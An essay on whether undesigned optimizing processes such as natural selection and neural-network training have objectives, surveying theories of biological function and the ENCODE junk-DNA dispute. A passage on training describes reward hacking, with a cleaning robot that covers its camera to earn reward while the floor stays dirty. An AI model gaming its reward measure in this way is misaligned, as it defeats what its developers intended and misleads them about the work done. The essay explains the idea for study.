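# When can an optimizing process that nobody designed be said to have an intended objective?

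## What could it mean to say that a process has an objective?

An optimizing process repeatedly changes something in a direction that people can describe as improvement by some measure. Examples include natural selection, the training of AI systems, and the work of the brain's reward circuitry, which evaluates outcomes and uses the results to change later behaviour. People often talk as if such processes had aims, saying that evolution "wants" genes copied or that the reward system "aims" at survival. The dispute over purpose in nature is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) recounts that Plato traced the purposes of living things to a divine craftsman, while Aristotle placed them inside the organisms themselves. The dispute now matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. A common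 argument there starts from the premise that evolution optimised humans for spreading their genes. Since humans nevertheless use contraception, the argument goes, an AI system might likewise not pursue what its developers trained it for.

The premise needs care, as an example in Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* shows. Sotala imagines owning 100 peppered moths and breeding them for a pale colour out of personal preference. A single gene sets the colour and has two alleles, or versions, one pale and one dark. At the start, 60 per cent of the alleles are pale. The breeder mates every moth with two pale alleles, three quarters of those with one of each, and half of those with two dark ones. In the next generation, 67.5 per cent of the alleles are pale. If birds instead removed the moths the breeder leaves unmated, because those moths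 are easier to see, the same equations would apply and the result would still be 67.5 per cent.

Birds really do this. Dark peppered moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees, and have declined since about 1970 as the bark has grown cleaner. The biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden over six years and counted those missing four hours after sunrise. Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed the results after his death in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). Of the 342 dark moths, 100 (29 per cent) had gone, compared with 963 (21 per cent) of the 4,522 pale ones. Majerus saw birds of nine species, including robins and blackbirds, take about a quarter of the missing moths. Cook and colleagues estimate that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was about 9 per cent lower than a pale one's, enough to explain why the dark form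 fell from 12 to 1 per cent of the local population between 2001 and 2007. Unlike the imaginary breeder, who wanted a paler population, the birds were only looking for food.

The birds brought about natural selection, which requires variation (some moths are darker than others), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more offspring). When all three hold, the more successful variants tend to become more common, without any foresight. Success is usually measured by fitness. LibreTexts' *One Locus Models of Selection* defines the fitness of a genotype, a given genetic make-up, as the expected number of offspring of an individual that has it. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1 per cent of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. If 1.33 per cent survive, its fitness is 4. A type with fitness 4 that starts out as common as a type with fitness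 3 makes up almost 90 per cent of the population after only seven generations.

In some insect species many individuals never reproduce, which is puzzling if fitness counts only an organism's own offspring. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin, 2024) discusses this puzzle. Inclusive fitness helps to explain these individuals because it measures an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through relatives it helps, who carry many of the same genes. A sterile worker that helps its mother raise more young can have high inclusive fitness.

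### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a process has an objective may mean only that some quantity rises or falls as the process runs. Mathematicians call such a quantity an objective function. This claim is weak by itself, because almost any process raises some quantity. For example, the total number of moths that birds have ever eaten rises every year. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) asks anyone who claims that a living system maximises X to define X exactly, explain what stops X from growing without limit, and ideally compare a measurement with the theoretical maximum.

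Bialek's example is the compound eye of an insect, an array of many small lenses. A lens of width *d* on a head of radius *R* covers an angle of about *d*/*R*, so smaller lenses give a finer picture. But light of wavelength λ spreads as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the picture by an angle of about λ/*d*, and this blur grows as the lenses shrink. The best compromise is where the two angles are equal, at *d* = √(λ*R*). Horace Barlow went through the drawers of a Cambridge museum and found that lens size does grow roughly as the square root of head size. This is a good result, and it contains no claim about anybody's aims or about how the eye got that way. Bialek finds it unclear what evolutionary theory implies about optimal performance, and gives the detection of single photons, the smallest units of light, as an example. Eyes that sensitive let an animal look for food and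 mates under a wider range of conditions, but the receptor cells use a great deal of energy, and nobody knows how to weigh that energy use against the benefit.

A different claim is that something has a function. The heart's function is to pump blood, but holding up glasses is not a function of the nose, even though noses do it. Functions usually imply a standard, so a heart that pumps badly is malfunctioning, not merely doing something else. On one leading account, a trait's function is the effect for which past selection preserved it. This account gives a function to the heart, which selection produced, but it does not follow that selection itself has one.

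The word may also describe behaviour. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) sets out a theory on which a system is goal-directed if it reaches some outcome from different starting points or by different routes (plasticity) and compensates for disturbances along the way (persistence). A falcon hunting across a field does both. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had tied such behaviour to negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal controls the correction.

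Finally, the speaker may mean that someone intended the result, as the breeder did.

### A river, a thermostat, a moth population and a neural network

A river running downhill fits the first claim, because its water loses gravitational energy as it descends, whether or not anyone intended that. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that rivers are goal-directed, on the ground that a river in a drought does nothing to replenish itself, while a thirsty animal looks for water. The contrast is not entirely clean, because water reaches the sea from many starting points and gets round boulders, which resembles plasticity and persistence. But the river lacks feedback. No signal from the sea corrects its course, so the water follows the local slope and can sit indefinitely in a mountain lake far above sea level. On a sufficiently permissive account of function, the river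 does have one, as the part of a valley that drains it.

The other three claims are all true of a working thermostat, so it is easy to mistake them for a single claim. The thermostat switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. The thermostat has a function, and its designer meant it to work this way. If an electrician wires it backwards, so that it heats a room that is already hot, its behaviour no longer tends towards the set temperature. Its function and the designer's intention do not change, which is why one can call it faulty.

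Conversely, parts that came together by accident could regulate a room's temperature without anyone having meant them to, and defenders of the behavioural theory accept this. On their view, as Tugby explains, a designer's intentions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine's goal-directedness. For example, an engineer could build a weapon that seeks out innocent people against the engineer's wishes. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a clock's maker had a purpose, but its hands are not working towards any final state. Goal-directed behaviour also doesn't guarantee steady progress on any simple quantity. A thermostat overshoots, and in a badly damped feedback system the swings grow.

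Memorial University's *Substitutional Load* models the moth population, where the quantity claim is true for a while and then false. On pale bark, the population's average fitness climbs from 0.95 to 1.0 within ten generations. Then the bark darkens, average fitness drops, and it climbs again as dark moths replace pale ones. This second climb reverses the colour change that accompanied the first. Pale wings on clean bark plausibly have the function of hiding the moth, but that function belongs to the wings, not to the population. Whether the population is goal-directed is harder to say. If a batch of dark moths is released into a clean wood, the birds will push the population back towards pale over the generations, which resembles persistence. But nothing in the wood compares the present population with a paler one. Individual birds and moths show plenty of goal-directed behaviour, but none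 of it concerns the population's colour.

The last case needs some explanation. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, developers write down a training objective, often a loss, which is a formula that gives a higher number the worse the network's outputs are. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. It works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

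*w*(new) = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the weights, ∇*L* for the slope of the loss and η for the step size. With a single weight and the loss (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 5 is 4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56. Further steps bring the weight closer to 3. Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the loss fluctuates as it falls.

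In reinforcement learning, the system acts and the training procedure assigns a number, called the reward, to what happens. The procedure then adjusts the system to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Reward in this sense is a signal used to change the system, whether or not the system wants it.

Gradient descent resembles the river in that each step follows the local slope, but it may have more in common with the moths. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) derives a family of update rules from inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, and counts stochastic gradient descent among the methods that follow them. But this mathematical likeness does not settle where the objective came from. *How Information Evolves* (2026) contrasts genetic algorithms, which are programs that search for solutions by imitating selection, with their natural counterpart. A programmer gives a genetic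 algorithm its measure of success in advance, whereas in nature some things persist longer than others without anyone having set a target.

Training a network falls on the programmer's side of that line, and still the claims come apart. Suppose that developers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera shows no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. The reward goes up and the floor stays dirty. Heylighen describes this as reward hacking, the exploitation of loopholes in the measure of success. The developers did intend something, but the formula was only their attempt to express it. (Alignment researchers use "outer objective" sometimes for the formula and sometimes for what the developers wanted.)

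Whether the trained network is itself goal-directed is a separate and disputed question. Heylighen argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no goals of their own because their goals come from users' prompts. This bears on whose goals they are, but a system can pass the behavioural test with goals that someone else supplies, as a thermostat does when a householder sets its temperature. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise a version of the test that counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it is optimising for some outcome. A mouse that runs through a maze to cheese passes, but its goal could be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Because the same run fits all three, they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.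 That seems too strong, since further trials with different food would rule out some of these goals, though Rajcic and Søgaard are right that trials will not rule out every rival description.

### Why "intended" needs an agent

To intend a result is to have it in mind and to be set on bringing it about. Even Rosenblueth and colleagues, who classified purposes by outward behaviour, traced the concept to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses the purpose, not the muscle movements. The breeder has pale moths in mind before any hatch. If a fungus kills the whole stock, the breeder has failed, but the intended result was still pale moths. If the pale moths turn out to be poor fliers, the breeder did not intend that, although the breeding produced it just as surely. These judgements depend on the breeder's state of mind, and nobody in the wood has a state of mind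 that could play the same part.

Some philosophers, whom an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls teleomentalists, model every kind of purpose on human intentions. Most of those who don't believe in a creator treat purpose in biology as a metaphor that the science could do without. Their opponents, the teleonaturalists, look for facts that involve no mind but make claims about biological purpose literally true. Both camps can agree that a process nobody designed has no intended objective in the strict sense. They disagree about how much of the idea still applies without an agent.

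In a weaker sense, a process's objective might be a quantity it raises or a function it has. It is often easiest to show that a process raises some quantity, but a process can raise many at once, and a rising quantity alone does not explain what it would mean for the process to go wrong. Function does explain this, because a thing can fail to perform its function. But the clearest examples of things with functions are hearts and wings, and it is not obvious that a process of selection can have a function in the same way.

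The idea of goal-directed behaviour is attractive here because it can apply to a whole system, but it has trouble with goals that the system never reaches. Tugby takes an example from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. The crouch is consistent with waiting for a mouse or waiting for a bird. Appealing to the cat's intention to decide between them would bring back the notion that the theory was supposed to replace. One can instead ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Asking the same kind of question about the moths makes it harder to claim that the process was aimed at pale wings, because the same birds would have turned the population dark if the bark had been darker.

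## What makes pumping blood, rather than making a noise, the function of the heart?

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise can be useful, since doctors listen to it to check whether the heart is healthy, but only pumping is the heart's function. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, just as Scheffler's cat can be waiting for a mouse that never comes. So a heart's function can't be just what it does, or what it does that is useful. According to the most influential account of functions, called the selected-effects or etiological account, hearts are for pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and their pumping explains why animals have hearts now.

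### Wright's formula and the leaking hose

The American philosopher Larry Wright set this line of thought going in 1973. According to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, Wright's article reoriented the debate, and much of the later work refined his idea, even when its authors denied it. Wright held that the function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

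Pumping satisfies both clauses. The thumping noise satisfies (b), since it is a consequence of the heart's being there, but not (a), since hearts are not there because they thump. Every effect a thing has satisfies (b), so (a) almost entirely determines which effects count as functions.

In 1976 Christopher Boorse replied with a counterexample. A rubber hose carrying chlorine gas to a laser springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The release of gas is a consequence of the leak, as (b) requires. The leak is also still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have repaired it. Wright's formula therefore gives the leak the function of releasing gas. Hardly anyone would accept that, because nothing would have malfunctioned if dirt had happened to plug the hole.

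Wright denied that "hearts are there because they pump" just means that hearts pumped in the past. Millikan (1989) objects in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that he never explained how a fact about what hearts do now could cause them to be there now. In her own account, the "because" is explicitly historical, and she specifies what kind of history a thing needs in order to have a function.

### Copies and genes

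Millikan defined "proper function" over two chapters of a 1984 book. Roughly, an item has the proper function of doing F if three conditions hold. The item was copied from earlier items, directly or through intermediate copies. Those earlier items did F, partly because of properties that the copying passed on. And the item exists because they did F.

Parents copy their genes, but they don't directly copy their hearts. Millikan therefore takes an organ's function to be, roughly, whatever earlier versions of the organ did that helped to spread the genes responsible for it. The leak in the hose is not a copy of any earlier leak, so it has no proper function, even though it persists because the scientist is unconscious.

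An item can also get its function from whatever produced it. A cuttlefish on an unfamiliar seabed may show a skin pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before, so no earlier copy of the pattern has hidden an animal. But the mechanism that changes the skin has the function of hiding the cuttlefish, and it normally does this by producing a pattern that matches the seabed. The new pattern therefore also has that function, which Millikan calls a derived proper function. It has this function even if the mechanism goes wrong and the pattern makes the cuttlefish stand out.

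Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, gives a definition that is closer to biology. An organ has the function of doing F only if organs of its type did F in the organism's ancestors, doing F added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness, and this caused natural selection to favour the genotype that gives rise to the organ. Leaks have no genotype, so the hose doesn't meet this definition either. The definition also excludes screwdrivers, words and customs, which have no genotype but are covered by Millikan's definition.

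The reference to the ancestors' fitness excludes some awkward cases. Some fruit flies carry a segregation distorter, a gene that disables sperm carrying its rival and so gets into far more than half of the offspring. Today's copies of the gene exist because earlier copies did this, but it still seems odd to call disabling sperm the gene's function when it does the fly no good. *Etiological Theories of Function* (Buller, 1998) discusses Godfrey-Smith's remedy, which requires the effect to benefit a larger system to which the item belongs. Neander's definition already includes a similar requirement.

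Buller also argues that philosophers had treated two theories as one. On the strong theory, a trait has a function only if selection favoured it over some alternative. On the weak theory, the trait need only have helped its bearers' ancestors to survive and reproduce, and been passed on as a result, even if there was never an alternative. Millikan's three conditions, taken literally, don't require an alternative, but Neander's do require selection.

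Another objection is that people can talk about functions without having natural selection in mind. William Harvey described the heart's role in moving the blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant that natural selection had favoured hearts for it. Millikan replies that she isn't trying to describe what people have in mind. Her definition is meant to identify what functions are, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, though people had talked about water long before they knew that. Unlike Millikan, Neander thinks that analysing concepts is a proper task for philosophers, but that the concept to analyse here is the one modern biologists use, which can't be learned from what Harvey thought.

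### What the history explains

Philosophers commonly want a theory of function to separate functions from lucky accidents, show how a trait's function can explain why the trait exists, and allow for malfunction. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, illustrates these requirements with zebras. Zebra stripes seem to deter biting flies, and they also entertain people on safari. If biologists are right about the flies, zebras have stripes because striped zebras suffered less from flies and left more offspring. Entertaining tourists is an accident because it played no part in why zebras have stripes.

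This also solves an old puzzle about how an effect could explain its own cause. Zebras today can have stripes partly because stripes kept flies away from earlier zebras, not because of the flies they will keep away tomorrow. This explains why zebras in general have stripes. In a later paper, Garson doubts that selection explains why one particular zebra has them, which depends on the genes it inherited and how it developed. A trait also doesn't have to be common to have a function. Only about 1 per cent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females, yet their unusual features have functions.

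Knowing what a trait was selected for may sometimes be only a small part of knowing why it is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this objection from Joshua Christie and colleagues, who point out that some traits help their bearers when rare and harm them when common, while others evolve together with the environment that selects them. Samir Okasha thinks the problem is less serious if populations usually settle into a stable state. Garson replies that it is often necessary to cite a trait's recent or partial contribution to fitness, even when the full explanation is more complicated. That seems fair, but it makes for a more modest claim about what functions explain. For example, the function of a male ruff's female-like plumage might help explain why the type hasn't died out without explaining why its frequency is 1 per cent.

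The greatest strength of the selected-effects account is probably that it explains malfunction. On this account, an organ's function depends on its history rather than its present condition, so a diseased heart can have the function of pumping blood even if it is unable to pump. The moth breeder's plan set a standard that dead moths could fall short of, and history can set such a standard without a planner.

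A trait's function can differ from what most instances of the trait do. Millikan points out that the typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate, though attracting a mate is still what it is for. So the fact that most hearts pump doesn't explain, without history, why a diseased heart ought to. She also questions what "normal conditions" could mean without history. Suppose that someone throws every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. If normal conditions for mice are the conditions that most mice are in, then Amos is disposed to explode under normal conditions. If they are the conditions that suit mice best, they include the absence of cats. Millikan concludes that one has to refer to something like the conditions in which the behaviour of earlier mice actually helped them survive.

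Paul Davies, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, denies that the account allows for malfunction. He argues that if having a certain function is what makes something a heart, then a thing that can't pump isn't a heart, and so can't be a broken one. Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that an organ's structure helps determine what kind of organ it is. Descent can also help determine this. A heart with a hole in it descends from a long line of hearts that pumped, and Millikan's definition depends only on that line.

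### Functions that lapse

Defining a trait's function by past selection requires a limit on how far back to look. If every effect that selection ever favoured counted as a function, old traits would have many functions that they no longer serve. A whale's small hip bones descend from bones that helped its ancestors walk, but nobody considers a whale defective because it can't walk. Feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, later kept animals warm, and later still helped them fly.

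In 1994 Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory to deal with this problem. It says that a trait's functions are the effects that explain why selection has maintained it recently. Walking is therefore no longer a function of the whale's hip bones, but flight is still a function of a bird's feathers if it has recently kept them in the population. Paul Griffiths had made a similar suggestion a year earlier, referring to the last period that was significant for the trait's evolution.

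The word "recently" is vague. A dark peppered moth on a pale trunk today might have wings that are failing in their function of hiding it, or its wings might have lost that function some time after the soot cleared. The theory doesn't say how many generations a trait takes to lose its function, and critics have complained that this makes the theory hard to test. But the vagueness matters little in most cases. Selection has presumably been weeding out bad hearts for as long as there have been hearts, so any reasonable cut-off gives the same answer for them.

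### Selection without copying

Garson thinks Millikan and Neander restrict functions too much in another way, because both tie functions to things that get copied. On his generalised theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused its differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. Differential retention means that some things last longer than others because of what they do, whether or not they copy themselves.

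Garson's main example comes from experiments on kittens by Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel in the 1960s. Most cells in a certain layer of a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. If an experimenter covers one eye from birth, most of these cells come to respond only to the other eye over the next few months, and they still do after the cover comes off. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps cells that respond to both. The connections, or synapses, from the open eye seem to drive out those from the covered one. Synapses don't reproduce, but the ones that remain are there because they carried visual information, so Garson says carrying it is their function.

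He supports this with what he calls an argument from parity of reasoning. People accept the selected-effects account because it separates function from accident, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. He argues that an account based on the retention of synapses also does all three, so requiring copying is arbitrary. By the same argument, learned behaviour can have functions. If a rat tries several things and keeps pressing a lever because the lever brings food, the function of the pressing is to bring food.

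Millikan could reach many of the same conclusions using derived functions. Natural selection presumably favoured brains with mechanisms that adjust their synapses to circumstances, and a synapse produced by such a mechanism would get its function from that mechanism. Brandon Conley prefers this solution, and Roloff also argues, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, that functions of this sort are needed. Garson thinks this explanation is needlessly indirect.

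The choice of selection history matters when two histories give the same item different functions. An antibody might have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles, yet selection within one person's body might give it the function of attacking healthy tissue. Harriet Fagerberg objects to a theory that gives the same item contrary functions. Garson accepts this consequence and adds that the traditional account has it too, because natural selection can act on individuals and groups at once. In water striders, for example, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection among groups works against it. If he is right, a trait that fails to perform the function one selection process gave it may still be performing the function another gave it.

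### Rocks on a beach

Without the requirement of copying, too many things could count as having functions. The leak in Boorse's hose lasted because of what it did. Hard rocks on a beach also last because they resist erosion, while the waves wear the soft ones away. Yet biologists don't say that hardness has the function of resisting erosion, or that a hard rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

Garson's defence depends on the words "within a population". A single leak has no population. He first argued that the rocks don't form one either, because members of a population affect one another's chances, and a rock on an open beach wears away at the same rate whatever happens to its neighbours. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks in which the waves make hard ones grind down soft ones. Garson responded that members of a real population interact with many others, not only with those next to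 them. He measured this by dividing the number of interacting pairs by the number of possible pairs. Ten rocks stacked in a flat triangle, four at the bottom and one at the top, have 18 pairs of neighbours out of 45 possible pairs, which gives 0.4. When several nerve endings compete for one muscle fibre, the success of any one means the failure of all the rest, so the figure is close to 1.

But rocks can also score highly. In a rockfall, or in a tumbler left running for a long time, almost every rock may hit almost every other. Peter Schulte proposed that rocks fail to form a population because they don't compete, meaning that one doesn't harm another's chances by improving its own. A hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one, and even suffers a little wear. Garson now accepts most of this but thinks that sharing resources is what matters. In his revised definition, the members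 of a population are of the same type, and each member's use of common resources affects the others' ability to use them. Animals at a waterhole qualify, whether they push each other aside or help each other drink, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they use no resources.

This excludes the rocks, but it is less clear whether it does so for a good reason. Bourrat (2021) objected that biologists use several notions of a population and that Garson had picked one arbitrarily. Garson answers that interactions exist whatever anyone thinks, whereas "the wolves of Idaho" depends on where somebody drew a line. That is a reason to require interaction, but rocks in a tumbler interact. To exclude them, Garson relies on the fact that biologists don't attribute functions to rocks. That fact shows that a good definition should leave rocks out, but not that shared resources are the reason.

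Some other cases suggest that they aren't. Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other, and counted this as natural selection. If one strain multiplies faster because it has an enzyme that breaks down a poison, then breaking down the poison is surely the enzyme's function. But on the revised definition it isn't, at least until food runs short and the bacteria compete for it. The definition may also count too many things as functions. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into certain gaps, which smooth bearings do more easily. If there are more bearings than gaps, the bearings compete for a shared resource, and their smoothness seems to acquire a function after all.

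Tim Lewens had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion from such cases. He thought that the reasons for saying natural selection creates functions apply equally to mere sorting, as when currents leave small pebbles at one end of a beach, and that looking for a principled line between real and "as-if" functions was a waste of time. That goes too far, because doctors could hardly do without the idea of malfunction, while nobody needs it to understand a beach. But Garson's argument from parity does apply to rocks too, since hardness explains why the surviving rocks are there and colour doesn't. Requiring copying again wouldn't settle the matter, because Schaffner's bearings are copied, and so, perhaps, are clay crystals, which Mark Bedau argued could undergo a form of natural selection.

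### A heart with no past

The best-known objection to the whole approach comes from a story Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. Davidson was interested in whether this Swampman would have thoughts, but the objection concerns its heart, which beats and keeps the creature alive just as Davidson's did. On the selected-effects account, Swampman's heart has no function, because it was not reproduced from earlier hearts and selection played no part in producing it.

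Millikan discusses a double of this kind and accepts that its heart has no function. She compares the heart to fool's gold, which has misled many people who knew what "gold" meant. In the actual world, she says, anything as complicated as a working heart has the right sort of history, so its present features are excellent evidence that it has a function, just as turning litmus red is good evidence of acidity without being what acidity is. Her argument doesn't depend on such a double being unlikely. If an accident did produce one, the evidence would be misleading. She even says that no part of the double could be defective, because no part is supposed to do anything.

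Neander can't dismiss imaginary cases so easily, because she thinks analysing concepts is part of the job. But she thinks the relevant concept is the one biologists use, so an ordinary person's reaction to the swamp case doesn't settle the question. In her 1996 paper *Swampman Meets Swampcow*, she considered a cow produced by the same sort of accident. Biologists classify animals and their parts largely by descent, and a creature with no ancestors isn't a cow, however much it looks like one. If biologists do classify this way, the replica's "heart" isn't straightforwardly a heart either.

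These replies show that the account is consistent, but its result is still uncomfortable. If a valve in the replica's heart tore, a surgeon would operate on it as on anyone else's, and would probably say that it had stopped working properly. Millikan can agree that the tear will kill the creature, and that the heart functions as a pump in the separate sense that it contributes to the circulation, but she can't say that the valve was supposed to hold.

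On Garson's version, the replica's brain would soon begin keeping some synapses at the expense of others, and the synapses it kept would then have functions. Its heart would still have none, even though it had been supplying those synapses with blood.

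## Can something have a function without a history of selection?

A surgeon mending a torn valve in Swampman's heart would need to know what the valve contributes to the circulation, but not where the heart came from. Two years after Wright's article, Robert Cummins published an account of function that starts from this kind of knowledge. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), he argued that scientists mention a part's function to explain how a larger system does something, not why the part is there. Philosophers now call this the causal-role account.

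Cummins supported his denial with the contractile vacuole, a small chamber that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to expel the water that seeps into them. Some marine species have vacuoles too, although they have the opposite problem. Cummins inferred that the processes that put vacuoles into organisms are insensitive to what vacuoles do. An organism has a vacuole because it inherited a genetic plan for one, and selection can weed out plans but can't rewrite them. This is a fair point about individuals, similar to Garson's doubt about the single zebra. But selection could still explain why organisms with vacuoles are common. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock accepts Cummins's view of what functional analysis is for, but thinks Cummins went too far in ruling out history altogether.

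### One heart with two functions

For Cummins, a function is always relative to an analysis, meaning an explanation of what a system can do in terms of simpler things that its parts can do. Relative to such an analysis, a part has the function of doing F if

(a) the part is capable of doing F in the system, and

(b) the analysis adequately explains what the system can do, partly by appealing to the part's capacity to do F.

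Suppose someone wants to explain how the body gets oxygen to its muscles. The lungs load oxygen into the blood, the heart pushes the blood through the arteries, the arteries direct it, and the thin walls of the capillaries let the oxygen out. No part can deliver oxygen alone, but in this arrangement they do it together. The heart's role in the explanation is to pump blood, so relative to this analysis, pumping is its function.

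Suppose someone wants to explain how a doctor with a stethoscope can detect a leaking heart valve. Healthy valves make a sound as they shut, and a leak adds a murmur. The chest wall and the tube carry the sound to the doctor, who has learned which sounds go with which faults. Here the system consists of the patient, the stethoscope and the doctor. The heart's role in the explanation is as a source of sound, so its function relative to this analysis is to make sound.

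On Cummins's account, the heart's function can differ from one analysis to another even though the heart itself stays the same. He gives the similar example of an assembly line that makes several products, where a worker's skill may be irrelevant to one product but be his function with respect to another. He thinks people say without qualification that hearts are for pumping because they usually have the analysis of circulation in mind.

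A trait can also keep a causal-role function after it stops helping the organism survive. Cummins imagines that flying stops helping pigeons survive, perhaps because they have plenty of food and no predators. He says enabling flight would still be a function of their wings as long as the pigeons flew. On Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, the wings would eventually lose that function.

### Too many functions and no broken hearts

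This makes it very easy for something to have a function. Millikan complained in 1989 that rain clouds would have the function of watering crops, since rain helps to explain how a field can grow them. An analysis of how Huntington's disease develops would likewise give a function to the repeated stretches of DNA that cause it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some commentators count this breadth as a virtue, while others find it too remote from the way biologists work.

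Cummins replies that some analyses are hardly worth giving. He imagines one that explains the "circulatory noise" of mammals as the combined sounds of the circulatory system's parts, with the heart supplying the throb. This may be true, but it only explains a noise by smaller noises. Cummins says that an analysis is more interesting if the parts' capacities are much simpler than the system's and different in kind, and if a lot depends on how the parts are organised. Explanations of thinking can do well by these standards, because components that only store ones and zeros can together solve logic problems.

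These standards count against circulatory noise, but not against the doctor with the stethoscope. Making a thump is much simpler than detecting a disease and quite unlike it, and the arrangement of heart, tube and trained listener matters a great deal. The rain cloud is somewhere in between. Cummins accepts that there is no sharp line and that this may be disappointing. The lack of one would be a serious defect in a theory meant to separate functions from everything else, but it matters less here because he was mainly offering a theory of one style of explanation.

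Clause (a) causes a different problem. If a part must be able to do F to have F as its function, then a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it can't be failing to perform it. Cummins sets aside the sense in which a designer's intention gives a device a function it can't perform, because he thinks natural scientists don't use it. Boorse similarly says that opening cans may be the intended function of a can opener that can't open them, or the typical function of can openers, but it isn't that can opener's function without qualification. Davies thinks that people who speak of malfunction are projecting their own expectations onto what they study.

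Defenders of the causal-role account could concede less, because what something is capable of depends on the conditions. A failing heart can't pump enough blood unaided, but it may be able to with medication or surgery. If the treatment works, the circulation recovers for the reason the original analysis gives. The analysis of a healthy circulation therefore also applies to a sick one, with the added condition that the heart is treated, and the heart is defective in the sense that it needs treatment. Similarly, a thermostat wired backwards can control the room's temperature once someone swaps the wires.

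This helps to explain why malfunctions are worth knowing about. But it doesn't settle which conditions a heart should be able to cope with. That standard has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of hearts, a statistical average or the patient's wishes. It also doesn't settle how much help to allow, since almost any lump of steel could open cans after enough work in a factory.

### Is 80 per cent of the human genome functional?

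In genetics, the choice between accounts of function can change the share of human DNA that counts as functional from perhaps a tenth to four fifths. Little more than 1 per cent of the human genome codes for proteins, and the ENCODE project set out to find what the rest does. In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the ENCODE Project Consortium counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encodes a defined product, such as a protein, or shows a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a protein binding to it. The consortium analysed 1,640 data sets, including experiments on 147 types of cell, and found that 80.4 per cent of the genome met this definition in at least one cell type.

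The same article also gives much lower figures. The DNA that cells copy into RNA, a related molecule, alone covers 62 per cent of the genome. Excluding RNA and the broader chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA, the total is 44.2 per cent. Places where the DNA lies open or a regulatory protein binds cover 19.4 per cent, and the consortium's most conservative count is 8.5 per cent. But news reports used the 80 per cent figure, and *Science* ran a headline about a "eulogy for junk DNA".

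Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, restate a criticism that Doolittle published in 2013. They argue that "junk" made sense only as a name for DNA without a selected-effects function, so showing that the DNA does something can't refute the claim that it is junk. ENCODE's definition, which they describe as a causal-role one, is looser than Cummins's, because he required a part to help explain something that a larger system can do. A protein can stick to a stretch of DNA without making any difference to the cell.

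Doolittle and Brunet also repeat a criticism of ENCODE's logic that Dan Graur and colleagues made in 2013. Genes that matter to an organism bind proteins and give rise to RNA, but it doesn't follow that all DNA that does these things matters. Cells are noisy, so some of this activity is bound to be accidental. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, compare ENCODE's reasoning to saying that a pedestrian hit by a car has the function of denting its hood.

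Comparisons with other animals make the 80 per cent figure harder to believe. Doolittle and Brunet put the lungfish's genome at about 36 times the size of the human one. If ENCODE's methods found activity in 80 per cent of that genome too, the lungfish would have 36 times as much functional DNA as a person. The Japanese pufferfish has roughly as many protein-coding genes as humans but only an eighth as much DNA, so 80 per cent of the human genome is more than six times the size of the pufferfish's entire genome.

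Biologists can use evolutionary constraint to estimate how much of a genome selection is preserving. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so DNA that matters usually changes more slowly than the rest. Early comparisons with mice suggested that selection was preserving about 5 per cent of the human genome. Doolittle and Brunet collect later estimates, including one of about 3 per cent, which Rands and colleagues revised to 8.2 per cent in 2014. The highest is 20 per cent.

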